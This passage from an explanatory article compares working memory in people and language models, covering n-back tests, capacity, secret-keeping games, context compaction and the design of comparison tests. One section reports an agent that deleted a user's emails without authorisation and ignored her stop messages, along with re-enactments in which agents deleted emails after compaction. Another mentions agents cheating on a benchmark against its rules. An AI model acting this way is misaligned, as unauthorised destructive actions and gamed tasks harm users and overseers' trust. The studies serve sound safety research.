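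All of Gong's models are small by current standards, and they had to answer with a single symbol. Weakening other letters helped larger models more, so the problem does not seem to go away with size within this range. But it may matter less when a model can write out its steps. Hu and Lewis asked models to write the letter from *n* places back before judging whether it matched. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the right letter 99% of the time at *n* = 2, 93% at *n* = 3 and 57% at *n* = 10. Models that wrote the right letter almost always made the right judgement. Writing the letter first seems to separate finding it from comparing it, which leaves finding it as the main difficulty.

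N-back is also only one kind of task, and it may be unusually favourable to probes. Models fail to use available information in other tasks too, but this explains a different share of the errors in each. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong variable's value, or another wrong value from the permitted set, a probe used by Karim and colleagues recovered the right value in 74% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance. In Ravulapalli and colleagues' noun-and-action task, probes recovered the right action on only about a third of errors.

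The human evidence is weaker still, because experimenters can't edit a single memory. They can replace a lure with an unrelated letter, but every explanation of lure errors predicts that this will reduce them. The evidence therefore supports a shared cause only in the broad sense that similar items compete when a person or a model has to use one of them. Whether the competition takes the same form in both is unknown.

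Researchers could get closer to an answer by asking people, immediately after they fell for a lure, where the matching letter had appeared. If people could usually answer correctly, they would resemble the models in having the right information but not using it. If they usually could not, the loss of position information would explain their errors better than it explains the models'. The result would need careful interpretation, because the question might prompt people to search their memory again.

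## Capacity in people and in models

To measure working memory capacity, researchers have to decide what to count and how accurate recall must be. The same decisions affect language models' scores, which range from 50 digits repeated almost perfectly to three or four pairs recalled moderately well.

### Seven items or four

People can typically repeat a list of about seven digits, a limit known as digit span. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) noticed that seven also turned up in other kinds of experiment, but suspected that this was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Miller also argued that people can remember more items by recoding several into one chunk.

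Cowan's estimate of four chunks applies when people have little chance to group or rehearse the items. It is consistent with a digit span of seven, because a person who repeats seven digits may be holding them as only three or four chunks.

Psychologists also disagree about what such a number means. In slot theories, working memory has a fixed number of places, each holding one chunk. A person with four slots who sees eight objects remembers four and nothing about the rest. In resource theories, people divide a limited resource among all the items, so they may remember something about all eight, but less about each. In interference theories, working memory has no fixed supply of slots or resources, and memories become less usable because they disrupt one another.

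Four is a literal count of items only in slot theories. In the other theories, it is the load at which memory becomes too poor to pass a particular test, so a stricter test would give a lower number.

Interference can take several forms. A cue may retrieve a neighbouring item, as in a swap error. Memories that share the same storage may distort one another. Items that share a feature may also compete for it, so that one of them loses it. Distortion from shared storage should be worst when items differ, whereas feature loss should be worst when they are alike. One series of experiments tested both predictions and supported only the first.

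Oberauer and colleagues judged that interference best explains the human evidence, and they rejected the idea that words are lost because they fade with time. For visual objects, the usual limit of two or three appears even with no delay before the test. They also cited evidence that people recall a list of letters followed by digits better than an equally long list of letters alone, which fits interference between similar items better than a fixed supply of slots or resources. Interference theories have more trouble explaining why very different materials, such as words and locations, also compete. Oberauer and colleagues therefore left open the possibility of an additional small general store, perhaps for a single chunk.

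Another reason to speak of a person's capacity is that people who do well on one working-memory test tend to do well on others, and on tests of reasoning. Oberauer and colleagues note that weak correlations between the tests would cast doubt on the idea of a single capacity.

### Ten memory tests for people and models

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* gave 50 people and nine models the same ten tests, ranging from digit span to remembering a story, a map or a set of crafting recipes. People recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model perfectly repeated lists of up to 20 digits. The models were also close to perfect on the other nine tests.

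The result shows that models are poor stand-ins for forgetful users. It does not measure a larger version of the same human ability, because the models could copy the digits from their input.

The researchers wanted models that could simulate those users, so they tried to make the models forget. They measured success by the similarity between the models' scores and people's. To calculate it, they rescaled the scores on each test to run from 0 to 1, measured how far the models' scores would have to move to match the human distribution, and subtracted this distance from 1. For example, if scores could run from 0 to 20 digits, and every person recalled 7 while every model recalled 20, the similarity would be 1 − 13/20 = 0.35.

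Telling the models to act like participants in a psychology experiment did not change how closely they resembled people on digit span. Reminding them that people have limited memory helped only a few models, although one Qwen model improved by 0.55. In a test where people in a story kept moving to new cities, both instructions made GPT-5.4 slightly less human-like. The main exception was story recall, where many models improved substantially.

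GPT-5.4 produced more human-like digit spans after reading five participants' digit-span answers, but not after reading their answers to a word-recognition test. It seems to have learned what digit-span scores look like without applying a general idea of limited memory.

Restricting what the models could use worked better. The researchers had each model read the material, write notes in a store with four labelled entries, a number based on Cowan's estimate, and then answer from the notes alone. Similarity rose by as much as 0.61 on digit span and 0.26 on word recognition. On questions about a Wikipedia passage, it rose by 0.29 for Llama 3 8B but did not change for Claude Opus 4.6. Each entry is free text, so four entries are not equivalent to four human chunks. A capable model can fit many facts into them, which may be why the limit had no effect on Claude's similarity in that task.

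The models still forgot differently from people. When people got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time. Models with the four-entry memory did so 94.1% of the time and often left off the end of the list. Models given the reminder about human memory did so 56.1% of the time and tended to make isolated mistakes.

In a trial application, the researchers used the models to predict which of two short biographies people would remember better. With the four-entry memory, Llama 3 8B agreed with people on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Other models did not improve consistently, so a model whose average scores are closer to people's may still not usefully predict what people will forget.

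### Storage and control

Holding information is only part of what working memory does. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), de Langis, Park and colleagues tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families on storage, manipulation and control. The human figures are rough estimates from earlier research:

| Test | Accuracy of the six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
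| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Remember numbers while checking sums | 92–99% | 53% |
| Remember words while judging sentences | 66–98% | 48% |
| Sort cards by a rule that changes | 12–32% | 77% |
| Respond to a middle letter despite conflicting neighbours | 40–60% | 93–96% |

Some models are worse at reversing digits than at repeating them, which suggests that a model can access information easily but still struggle to rearrange it. Induction heads may contribute to the difference, since they help a model find what came after a digit and reversal requires what came before. However, the nine models in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* were close to perfect at reversing digits too, so the difficulty depends on the model, the length of the list and the procedure.

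In the card-sorting test, participants must work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. With instructions adapted from the human test, the models did no better than choosing among the three rules at random, which would give about 33%. With added advice on strategy, the best model reached 52%.

People with larger working-memory spans tend to do better on such tests of control. De Langis and colleagues found no comparable link in models and concluded that weak control limits models more than a lack of working memory does. The six models' spans were mostly near perfect and so varied little, which makes the result weak evidence that no link exists. It is better evidence that a high span does not guarantee good control.

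Some of these failures also became much less common when models could reason before answering. Accuracy with conflicting letters rose from 47% to 91% in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 64% to 98.5% in a Qwen model with 32 billion. Reasoning helped much less with card sorting, where models often lost track of the task in very long chains of thought.

### Holding an unstated number

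People can keep something in mind without saying it, such as a number they have chosen for a guessing game. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models from 2024 and 2025 could do the same. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. Whatever number the model had chosen, only one of the ten questions should get a "yes", so the ten rates of "yes" answers should add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was 0.05 or less.

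One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09, close to the correct total of 1, but its total was 2.18 when the numbers went up to 3 and almost zero when they went up to 40. Even a total of exactly 1 would not show that a model had chosen a number, because a system that said "yes" to each of the ten questions 10% of the time would also have a total of 1.

In another test, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stable hidden choice of object. But when they named the object at every step and gave the model correct rankings of all the objects, the share of games without contradictions rose only to 27.5%, so most of the failures seem to have another cause.

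Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, explain why it is difficult for a model to host games like Hangman in an ordinary chat. Suppose the visible letters fit both "cave" and "game", and the player guesses G. The correct reply depends on the secret word, but a model that sees only the public conversation is equally likely to say yes whichever word is secret, so it cannot always be right. The proof assumes that the secret could be either word. A model that always chose "game" could work out the word again on every turn and never make a mistake.

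Baldelli and colleagues tested whether four open models could keep a secret in Hangman and a medical guessing game. They copied each game after four turns, asked for the secret in one copy, and asked the model to confirm or deny five possible secrets in the others. Without private memory, the models answered consistently in 2% to 26% of runs across the two games. When the surrounding software had them rewrite private notes on every turn, consistency rose to between 76% and 100% in Hangman but ranged from 18% to 96% in the medical game, so private notes were not always enough.

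Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, distinguished making a choice from retaining it. Two open models had to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When later asked for their choice, they spread their answers across the options. The text before that question was the same in every run, so a model could not have retained a different choice in each run. When the context stated which option was the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

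These tests therefore show that the models often never made a choice, not that they forgot one. Writing out their reasoning can give models a record of the choice. Huang and colleagues also asked models to think of four numbers and rearrange them in several steps that should always leave two particular numbers matching. Models that answered directly succeeded at most 26% of the time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 97% and 100% of the time.

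### How many bindings a model can recall

The length of a context window limits how much text a model can receive, but it doesn't measure how many facts in that text the model can use. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured how many bindings models can recall. They gave models texts that paired *K* names with tasks, sometimes with added filler, and then asked for the task belonging to one name. With 25 possible answers, chance accuracy was 4%.

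They compared each model's recall with its own accuracy on a single pair. If *p*(*K*) is recall with *K* pairs, *C* is recall with one pair and *b* is chance, the share of performance retained is

*r*(*K*) = (*p*(*K*) − *b*) / (*C* − *b*)

The midpoint, *K*<sub>50</sub>, is the number of pairs at which *r* falls to one half. For a model that scores 96% with one pair, recall at *K*<sub>50</sub> is 50%. Recall declines gradually, so *K*<sub>50</sub> is not the number of pairs that the model recalls reliably.

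Across 11 models from four families, all with at most 3 billion parameters, the midpoint followed

*K*<sub>50</sub> = *c* · *N*<sup>0.82</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. Doubling a model's size therefore raised the midpoint by a factor of about 1.8, although the uncertainty in the exponent allows anything from 1.6 to 2.4. Size explained 73% of the variation. A twelfth model's midpoint was beyond the largest load tested.

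There are good reasons not to extend this law to current large models. Ravulapalli and Chadha found it after inspecting the data, and the models they studied are small. In a coarser test of models with up to 12 billion parameters, the Pythia models fell below half of their single-pair performance at three to six pairs, and this threshold changed little between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. The median threshold was 3 pairs for models with older training recipes and 16 for newer ones. The law also fails for very small models. It predicts 0.14 pairs for a transformer with 5 million parameters, but such models learned to handle about 3.7 when trained directly on the task.

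Adding pairs also makes the text longer, so the experiment does not fully separate the number of bindings from the distance to the answer. The measured effect of filler depends on the baseline. After 256 tokens of filler, the median midpoint was 54% of its previous value when the researchers used accuracy without filler as the baseline, but 96% when they used accuracy with filler. Much of the loss of accuracy already appeared with a single pair, and the second baseline leaves out that loss.

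### Why the required accuracy can change the ranking

Two models can swap places when a task demands higher accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe the fall in performance with the curve

*r*(*K*) = 1 / (1 + (*K*/*K*<sub>50</sub>)<sup>β</sup>)

where a larger β means a steeper fall. The load at which a model still retains a share *q* of its performance is then

*K*<sub>q</sub> = *K*<sub>50</sub> · ((1 − *q*)/*q*)<sup>1/β</sup>

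Suppose model A has a midpoint of 20 pairs and β = 1, while model B has a midpoint of 12 and β = 2:

| Share of performance retained | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 pairs | 12 pairs |
| 80% | 5 pairs | 6 pairs |
| 90% | 2.2 pairs | 4 pairs |

Model A has the higher midpoint, but model B is better for a task that requires 90%. The order changes at about 74%. Ravulapalli and Chadha did not observe such a reversal, but their models with higher midpoints tended to have shallower curves, a combination that makes a reversal possible.

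Real tasks also require a certain absolute accuracy, and a model that gets only 85% right with one pair can't meet a requirement of 90%, whatever its midpoint. Tasks that need several bindings at once are more demanding. If a model recalls each of ten bindings 95% of the time, it could recall all ten anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time, depending on how much its errors coincide, and would do so about 60% of the time if they are independent.

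### Uses of "capacity" that carry over

The term "working memory capacity" is useful for models when it means the load they can handle at a stated accuracy on a stated task. For example, an engineer who finds that a model recalls eight assignments with 95% accuracy after 1,000 words of other text could reasonably use that result to decide how many to give it at once. The engineer would need a separate test to find out whether the model can update or reorder those assignments.

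A model's recall declines gradually, and the midpoint of the decline depends on the filler and the baseline, so the evidence does not support describing a model as having a fixed number of slots. A digit span of 20 or 50 also does not mean that a model has several times a person's working memory, because the model can copy the digits.

In people, working-memory capacity is a general trait that predicts other abilities, but it is too early to treat it that way in models. Larger and newer models tend to improve at many things at once, so researchers would need to show that models with higher capacity also do better on other tasks after accounting for size and training. A model's ability to remember a choice it made privately needs to be considered separately, because it can depend on whether the surrounding software saves the model's notes between turns.

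## Summaries that drop information

A model can give an old value even when the current one is still in its input. Compaction, however, removes the original text, so the model can lose information, as people do.

### How compaction works

Products differ in the details, but compaction usually runs as follows:

1. The software around the model counts the tokens in the session and starts compaction when they reach a threshold. A testing tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sets this at 90% of the context window by default.
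2. The software asks a model, usually the one doing the task, to summarise the session. The request typically mentions the goal, the progress so far and the next steps.
3. The summary replaces the older messages. Some systems keep the latest messages word for word.
4. The model continues from the summary. When the context window fills up again, the next summary draws on the previous one.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens to roughly 550 tokens, an average reduction by a factor of 182. Summaries of much shorter histories were about as long, so the summary of a long session has room for a smaller share of its details.

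The model writing the summary also has to predict what later steps will need. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* advises developers to write their own summary prompt if the default one produces summaries that drop something important.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a person's email and calendar. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a separate inbox before using it on her real one.

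Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost this instruction in the process. It began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent several messages from her phone, including "Stop don't do anything", but the agent continued until she ran to the computer hosting it.

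Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue diagnosed the cause herself. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had earlier removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. Compaction also can't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, since she sent them after the deletions began. According to commenters cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", which Yue's longer messages may not have triggered.

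Wang and colleagues re-enacted the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until instructed. Compaction began at 100,000 tokens and used OpenClaw's summary prompt. The user then said something like "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them. In one of these, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). The 100 sessions came from only 20 different summaries, each continued in five ways, so these percentages are less certain than they would be with 100 separate sessions.

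Repeating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Losing the rule was therefore an important cause of the deletions, but not the only one.

### How often rules survive

Wang and colleagues call such rules side constraints, meaning instructions that govern how a model does a task and stay in force for the rest of the session, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf." They inserted each of 15 constraints into 50 long histories, which gave 750 test cases for each of three settings: chat, tool use and online research. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each summary still stated the constraint. A person checked 50 of the summaries and reached the same verdict as GPT-5.4 on all of them.

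On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. This figure includes two cruder methods, one of which simply kept the last five turns, and these preserved almost nothing. Among the models that wrote summaries, the results varied widely with the model, the prompt and the setting:

| Model and summary prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
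| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which may explain its advantage in tool use and research. GPT-5.4-mini did better overall even though its histories were more than twice as long. The chat results probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations. A rule from the first conversation might reasonably seem irrelevant by the last, although the inserted rules began with "For the rest of this session".

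Rules near the end of a history survived best. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, summaries of tool-use sessions kept 36% of rules from the beginning, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Some question-answering tests instead found a U-shaped curve, with the worst results in the middle. Wang and colleagues suggest that rules survive better when they are closer to the request for a summary, which comes last. In support of this explanation, halving the length of the history raised survival to 59% at the beginning and left it almost unchanged at the end.

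### Having the rule and following it

To see whether lost rules affect behaviour, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a request that tested the rule. The model either chose between two replies or acted freely, with tools such as one for sending email. For six of the constraints, it complied at these rates:

| What the model received | Choosing a reply | Acting freely |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 43% | 28% |
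| Full history with the rule | 66% | 73% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 49% | 32% |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | 97% | over 99% |

The first row matters because a model can comply by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate effective retention:

ER = (*c*<sub>summary</sub> − *c*<sub>without</sub>) / (*c*<sub>added</sub> − *c*<sub>without</sub>)

Each *c* is a compliance rate from the table. The result is 1 if the summary works as well as a fresh reminder, and 0 if it works no better than never giving the rule. It was about 0.11 when the model chose a reply and 0.06 when it acted freely.

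The same calculation for the full history with the rule gives about 0.42 and 0.63. A rule given at the start of a long session had therefore lost much of its effect before compaction, and compaction removed most of what remained. Restating the rule at the end restored nearly all of the rule's original effect.

Explicitly asking for rules in the summary prompt helped, but even the better of two models kept only 38% of them in the chat setting. Keeping the rules in a separate list worked much better. A small model noted any lasting rule in each user message, and the software appended the list to the summary. The lists contained 90% to 95% of the rules, and compliance rose to between 93% and 96%.

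These tests don't measure what happens when a user withdraws a rule. The procedure adds new rules to the list and skips duplicates, but has no step for removing withdrawn ones. An agent could therefore keep refusing to delete emails after the user had approved deleting them.

### What task scores miss

Developers who check only whether an agent finishes its work might not notice dropped rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long tasks, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program without its source code, and varied how early compaction began.

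Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lower threshold and only twice at the higher one. GPT-5.3-Codex was the exception, scoring about 60% on reproducing papers with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, but 38% at 160,000. The study covers only a few tasks from each benchmark, so it could miss small effects.

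The scores held up partly because the agents' work was on disk, so an agent could reopen a file that was no longer in its context. But a rule in the original instructions may have no other copy. The program-rebuilding task had three rules against cheating: no copying the original, using the internet, or wrapping the original program in new code. The summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist, yet the average summary dropped 2.73 of the three rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, 1.76 with GPT-5.4 and 0.51 with Claude Opus 4.6.

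On average across the three models, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 rules and the tenth was missing 1.93. Once a summary leaves out a rule, later summaries have nothing to copy it from. Opus dropped the fewest rules and compacted less often than the others, so some of the increase may also come from having fewer Opus summaries later in the sequence. The agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so missing rules can't explain why they began.

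Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied when compaction began. The summaries dropped 19% of them overall, but the rate depended on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Share dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

The overall loss is far lower than in Wang and colleagues' tests, so 17% is a poor estimate of how many instructions survive in everyday coding. The difference between the kinds of instruction is more informative. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model bases its summary on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the instruction not to touch certain files. They did not measure whether the agents then broke the missing rules.

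### Outdated entries in external memory

Some systems store facts about the user outside the context window and add the relevant ones to the input when the user asks a question. These systems don't rely on one short summary, but the store can contain both an old fact and the information that replaced it.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested this with 400 cases in which new information overturns an old fact without mentioning it. For instance, a user who lives in Seattle might later talk about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The best existing memory system tested, LightMem, answered 17.8% of questions correctly. Its underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, scored 8.7% when given the conversation directly, so the memory system was not the main source of difficulty.

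LightMem usually stored the new information and retrieved it. When the question was whether the old fact still held, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases, but the answer was still wrong in 56% of those. When the question was worded as if the old fact were true, 99% of answers were wrong despite the new evidence.

Much of the problem arose when LightMem saved the new information. In 60.5% of cases, it found the old entry among the three most closely related ones, but it flagged only 3.3% of these old entries for an update. A prototype that marked old entries as outdated when saving new information scored 68% with the same underlying model. Chao and colleagues designed both the prototype and the test, so its advantage may be smaller on other tests.

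A summary produced by compaction may omit a rule that still applies. External memory may have the opposite problem of keeping outdated facts.

### Memory for gist

People remember the gist of what they hear much better than the exact words. In an experiment Jacqueline Sachs published in 1967, people listened to short passages and then judged whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. After about half a minute of further speech, they were poor at noticing changes in wording but still noticed changes in meaning, such as Galileo sending a letter instead of receiving one.

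Memory for gist doesn't explain why summaries lose rules such as "don't act until I tell you to." A compacted history keeps the goal of a task and loses the wording, much as Sachs's listeners remembered the meaning of a sentence better than its wording. But those listeners were good at noticing changes in meaning, and leaving out the rule changes the meaning of the request.

People sometimes remember a statement but forget its qualification. Ian Skurnik and colleagues reported in 2005 that older adults who were told three times that a claim was false were more likely to remember it as true three days later than those who were told once. Repetition had made the claim familiar, and they had forgotten the warning. The result resembles a summary that keeps "delete old emails" but drops "after I approve", though the cause is different. In Wang and colleagues' summaries, repeating a rule made it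 more likely to be kept.

The closest human parallel to repeated compaction is a set of experiments that Frederic Bartlett described in 1932. One person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on. The stories became shorter and lost details. Repeated compaction shares part of the cause, because each writer has only the previous version to work from.

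### Memory for intentions

Prospective memory is remembering to act on an intention later, such as buying milk on the way home. Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced a common laboratory test for it in 1990. People work on one task and must also press a key whenever a particular word appears. Nobody reminds them, so they have to remember to press the key while working on the task.

People may fail to carry out an intention because they have forgotten it, or because they still know it but don't think of it at the right moment. An agent whose summary has dropped "show me the draft before sending anything" resembles someone who has forgotten the intention. An agent that still has the rule in its context window but sends the email without showing the draft is more like someone who knows the intention but doesn't think of it in time. The full-history results suggest that this second kind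 of failure is also common in models, although they don't show that it has the same cause as in people.

The difference matters because a reminder of the rule fixes the first kind of failure only if someone knows that the rule is missing. People rarely know when they forgot an intention, but compaction happens at a recorded moment, and software can save the earlier text. OpenClaw's *Compaction* states that the full history stays on disk, so a user can compare it with what the model received afterwards. Software can also copy a rule word for word into each new context, while people have to write it down and look at the note.

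However, developers can't always inspect the summary. OpenAI returns its compacted history in an encrypted form that is "not intended to be human-interpretable". A developer who uses this feature can keep the original messages but can't check whether the summary includes a particular rule.

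## Designing tests that compare models with people

A test can compare people with models only if differences in their scores come from how they handle the task, and not from how the researchers ran it. Such a human-comparable evaluation should meet four conditions:

1. People and models do the same task, and the researchers have checked that both understood it.
2. The conditions match, or the researchers have measured how much each mismatch matters.
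3. The scoring records which wrong answer each participant gave.
4. The human results come from the same version of the test and show how much people differ from one another.

Even large comparisons can fail to give people and models the same version of a task. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with people on 13 psychological tasks. The human data came from earlier experiments, and no human participants took the text versions that the models received, so some of the differences may come from adapting the tasks to text.

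### Three aims

The right test conditions depend on what the researchers want to know. To rank people and models by ability, they should let each work as it normally would. People can take notes, models can reason in writing, and accuracy is the main measure.

Comparing the errors of models and people requires a test on which both make many mistakes, and a way to sort those mistakes by kind. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) call a system human-level if it matches people's accuracy and human-like if it shows similar errors, uncertainty and variation, so a system can be one without the other. In Hou and colleagues' 2-back task, people and models both answered "match" more often to lures than to other non-matching letters. But their overall patterns of errors were quite different, because the models also answered "match" to 33% of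 the ordinary non-matches, compared with 7% for people.

To test whether a failure has the same cause in people and models, researchers need to change the suspected cause in both. A negative result doesn't show that the model lacks the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that a model can add numbers even if it uses a general method unlike ours.

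### Performance and competence

A person or model can give a wrong answer despite having the ability to give the right one. Psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability someone has, from performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that comparisons with machines need the same distinction.

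Two of Firestone's examples come from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that appear to float, so they may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim, with sign language instead. Nim learned some words but not the grammar. The fairer test revealed a hidden ability in babies, but with Nim it made the apparent difference between chimpanzees and people more convincing.

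Firestone describes three ways to make a comparison fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people the machines' limits, or adapt the task to each.

Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, applied the first approach to memory. They showed 100 people short passages, one word at a time and several times in a row, and sometimes asked for the next word. On one passage, the accuracy of GPT-2, a small early model, correlated with people's at 0.87 during the first showing. The correlation fell to 0.24 during the second and 0.05 during the third, because GPT-2 could copy the passage almost perfectly while people improved only gradually. A test that used only the first showing would have found a close match, but it would hardly have tested memory. The researchers then made attention in one middle layer give more weight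 to recent words, and set the amount of extra weight by fitting it to people's answers on one passage. This brought GPT-2's accuracy on repeated showings of the other passages closer to people's.

For the second approach, Firestone cites an experiment with images that look meaningless to people but that image classifiers confidently label as, say, a crossword puzzle. The classifiers have to pick from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance. The equivalent in a memory test is to let people keep the text in view while they answer, because a transformer can still access the text in its context.

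A task adapted for a model can use different materials as long as they make comparable demands. A list that is moderately hard for a person may be trivial for a model, so the model may need a longer one.

### Matching the conditions

The most important design choice is whether people can look back at the text. In Hou and colleagues' word-learning task, the models still had the written list in their input and recalled 13.5 of the 16 words on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people. People then improved with each repetition, but the models did not. Hou and colleagues rightly decline to treat the models' results as a learning curve, since the models had little to learn.

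Presentation speed affects people but not transformers, and a deadline can cause hurried errors unrelated to memory. Researchers should therefore test people at more than one speed before they attribute a difference between people and models to memory.

Instructions and practice can reverse the result of a comparison between models and people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people matched verbs to their subjects in nested sentences better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

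*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes such mismatches less likely. It stores an experiment's instructions, materials and answer options in one file, and generates both the web page for people and the prompt for models from that file. A researcher still has to decide whether the text stays on the screen.

The answer format can introduce errors. When Hou and colleagues asked 54 models to bet one or two sweets on their answers, 37 always placed the same bet. The researchers retested 51 of the models with the bets labelled A and B, then swapped the labels. Thirty chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. In tests of updates, multiple choice can also change the kind of errors a model makes. Guo and colleagues found that old values made up 82% of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers when it answered freely, but only 29% when it chose from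 options, although its accuracy was nearly the same.

Researchers also have to decide how much a model may write before answering. A model that copies out the relevant facts resembles a person with pen and paper, so it is suitable for comparing ability but not for comparison with someone answering from memory. Reporting results with and without written reasoning shows how much the reasoning contributes.

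A model's training data may include a well-known experiment. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) recommend new wording, several versions of each task and a shuffled order of answers. Newly generated random lists also help, because the model can't have memorised their answers.

### When a model does a different task

Dongyu Gong and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 did much worse at 2-back and 3-back than at 1-back. They concluded that the model had a working-memory limit of about three items, similar to people's. Hu and Lewis used the same letter sequences to check whether models were doing the task at all.

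The letters that the models wrote before each judgement showed which comparison they were making. Each test began with instructions and a complete worked example. The models were all perfect at 1-back, but then fell into three groups, which one model from each can represent:

| Model | Right letter at 2-back | Right letter at 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-14B | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 57% | 36% |
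| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 93% |

These figures may not show how many letters each model can hold, although read as memory scores they suggest one for Qwen, about two for Gemma and at least three for Llama. When told to do 2-back, Qwen consistently wrote the letter from one place back, so it was doing 1-back almost perfectly. Hu and Lewis then gave it short practice sequences with corrections, as an experimenter might with a confused volunteer. After ten sequences, Qwen had still not got two in a row right.

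Gemma began with the correct task, 2-back, but drifted into 1-back about halfway through the sequence. To find out why, Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers. The more 1-back answers its history contained, the more it continued to give them. Its average score therefore combined correct 2-back answers with 1-back answers that its earlier mistakes had made more likely.

Hu and Lewis conclude that misunderstanding the task, or failing to stick to it, explains at least part of the poor performance. They don't rule out that some models may have a memory limit. A study that scored only "match" and "no match" answers could easily have missed the problem, because a model doing 1-back instead of the assigned task gets many of the answers right.

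Copying the human procedure does not guarantee a fair test. Practice with feedback lowered Llama's 3-back accuracy from 93% to 62%. A series of worked examples of increasing difficulty helped it at larger distances, raising its 10-back accuracy from 57% to 72%.

A minimum score is a weak check on a model's understanding of the task. Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the 32 models that answered "match" reliably more often on true matches than on non-matches. Nineteen of these still averaged below 60% accuracy across the two kinds of trial, where guessing gives 50%. A more informative check is to list in advance the wrong tasks a model might plausibly be doing and count how many of its answers fit each one.

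### A test of updated values

The following design applies these lessons to old-value errors. Participants read 30 short sentences about people who travel between cities, and then answer one question, such as "Where is Mira now?" Each list has a control version without updates. A shortened pair looks like this:

| Line | List with updates | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira is in Oslo. | Mira is having lunch. |
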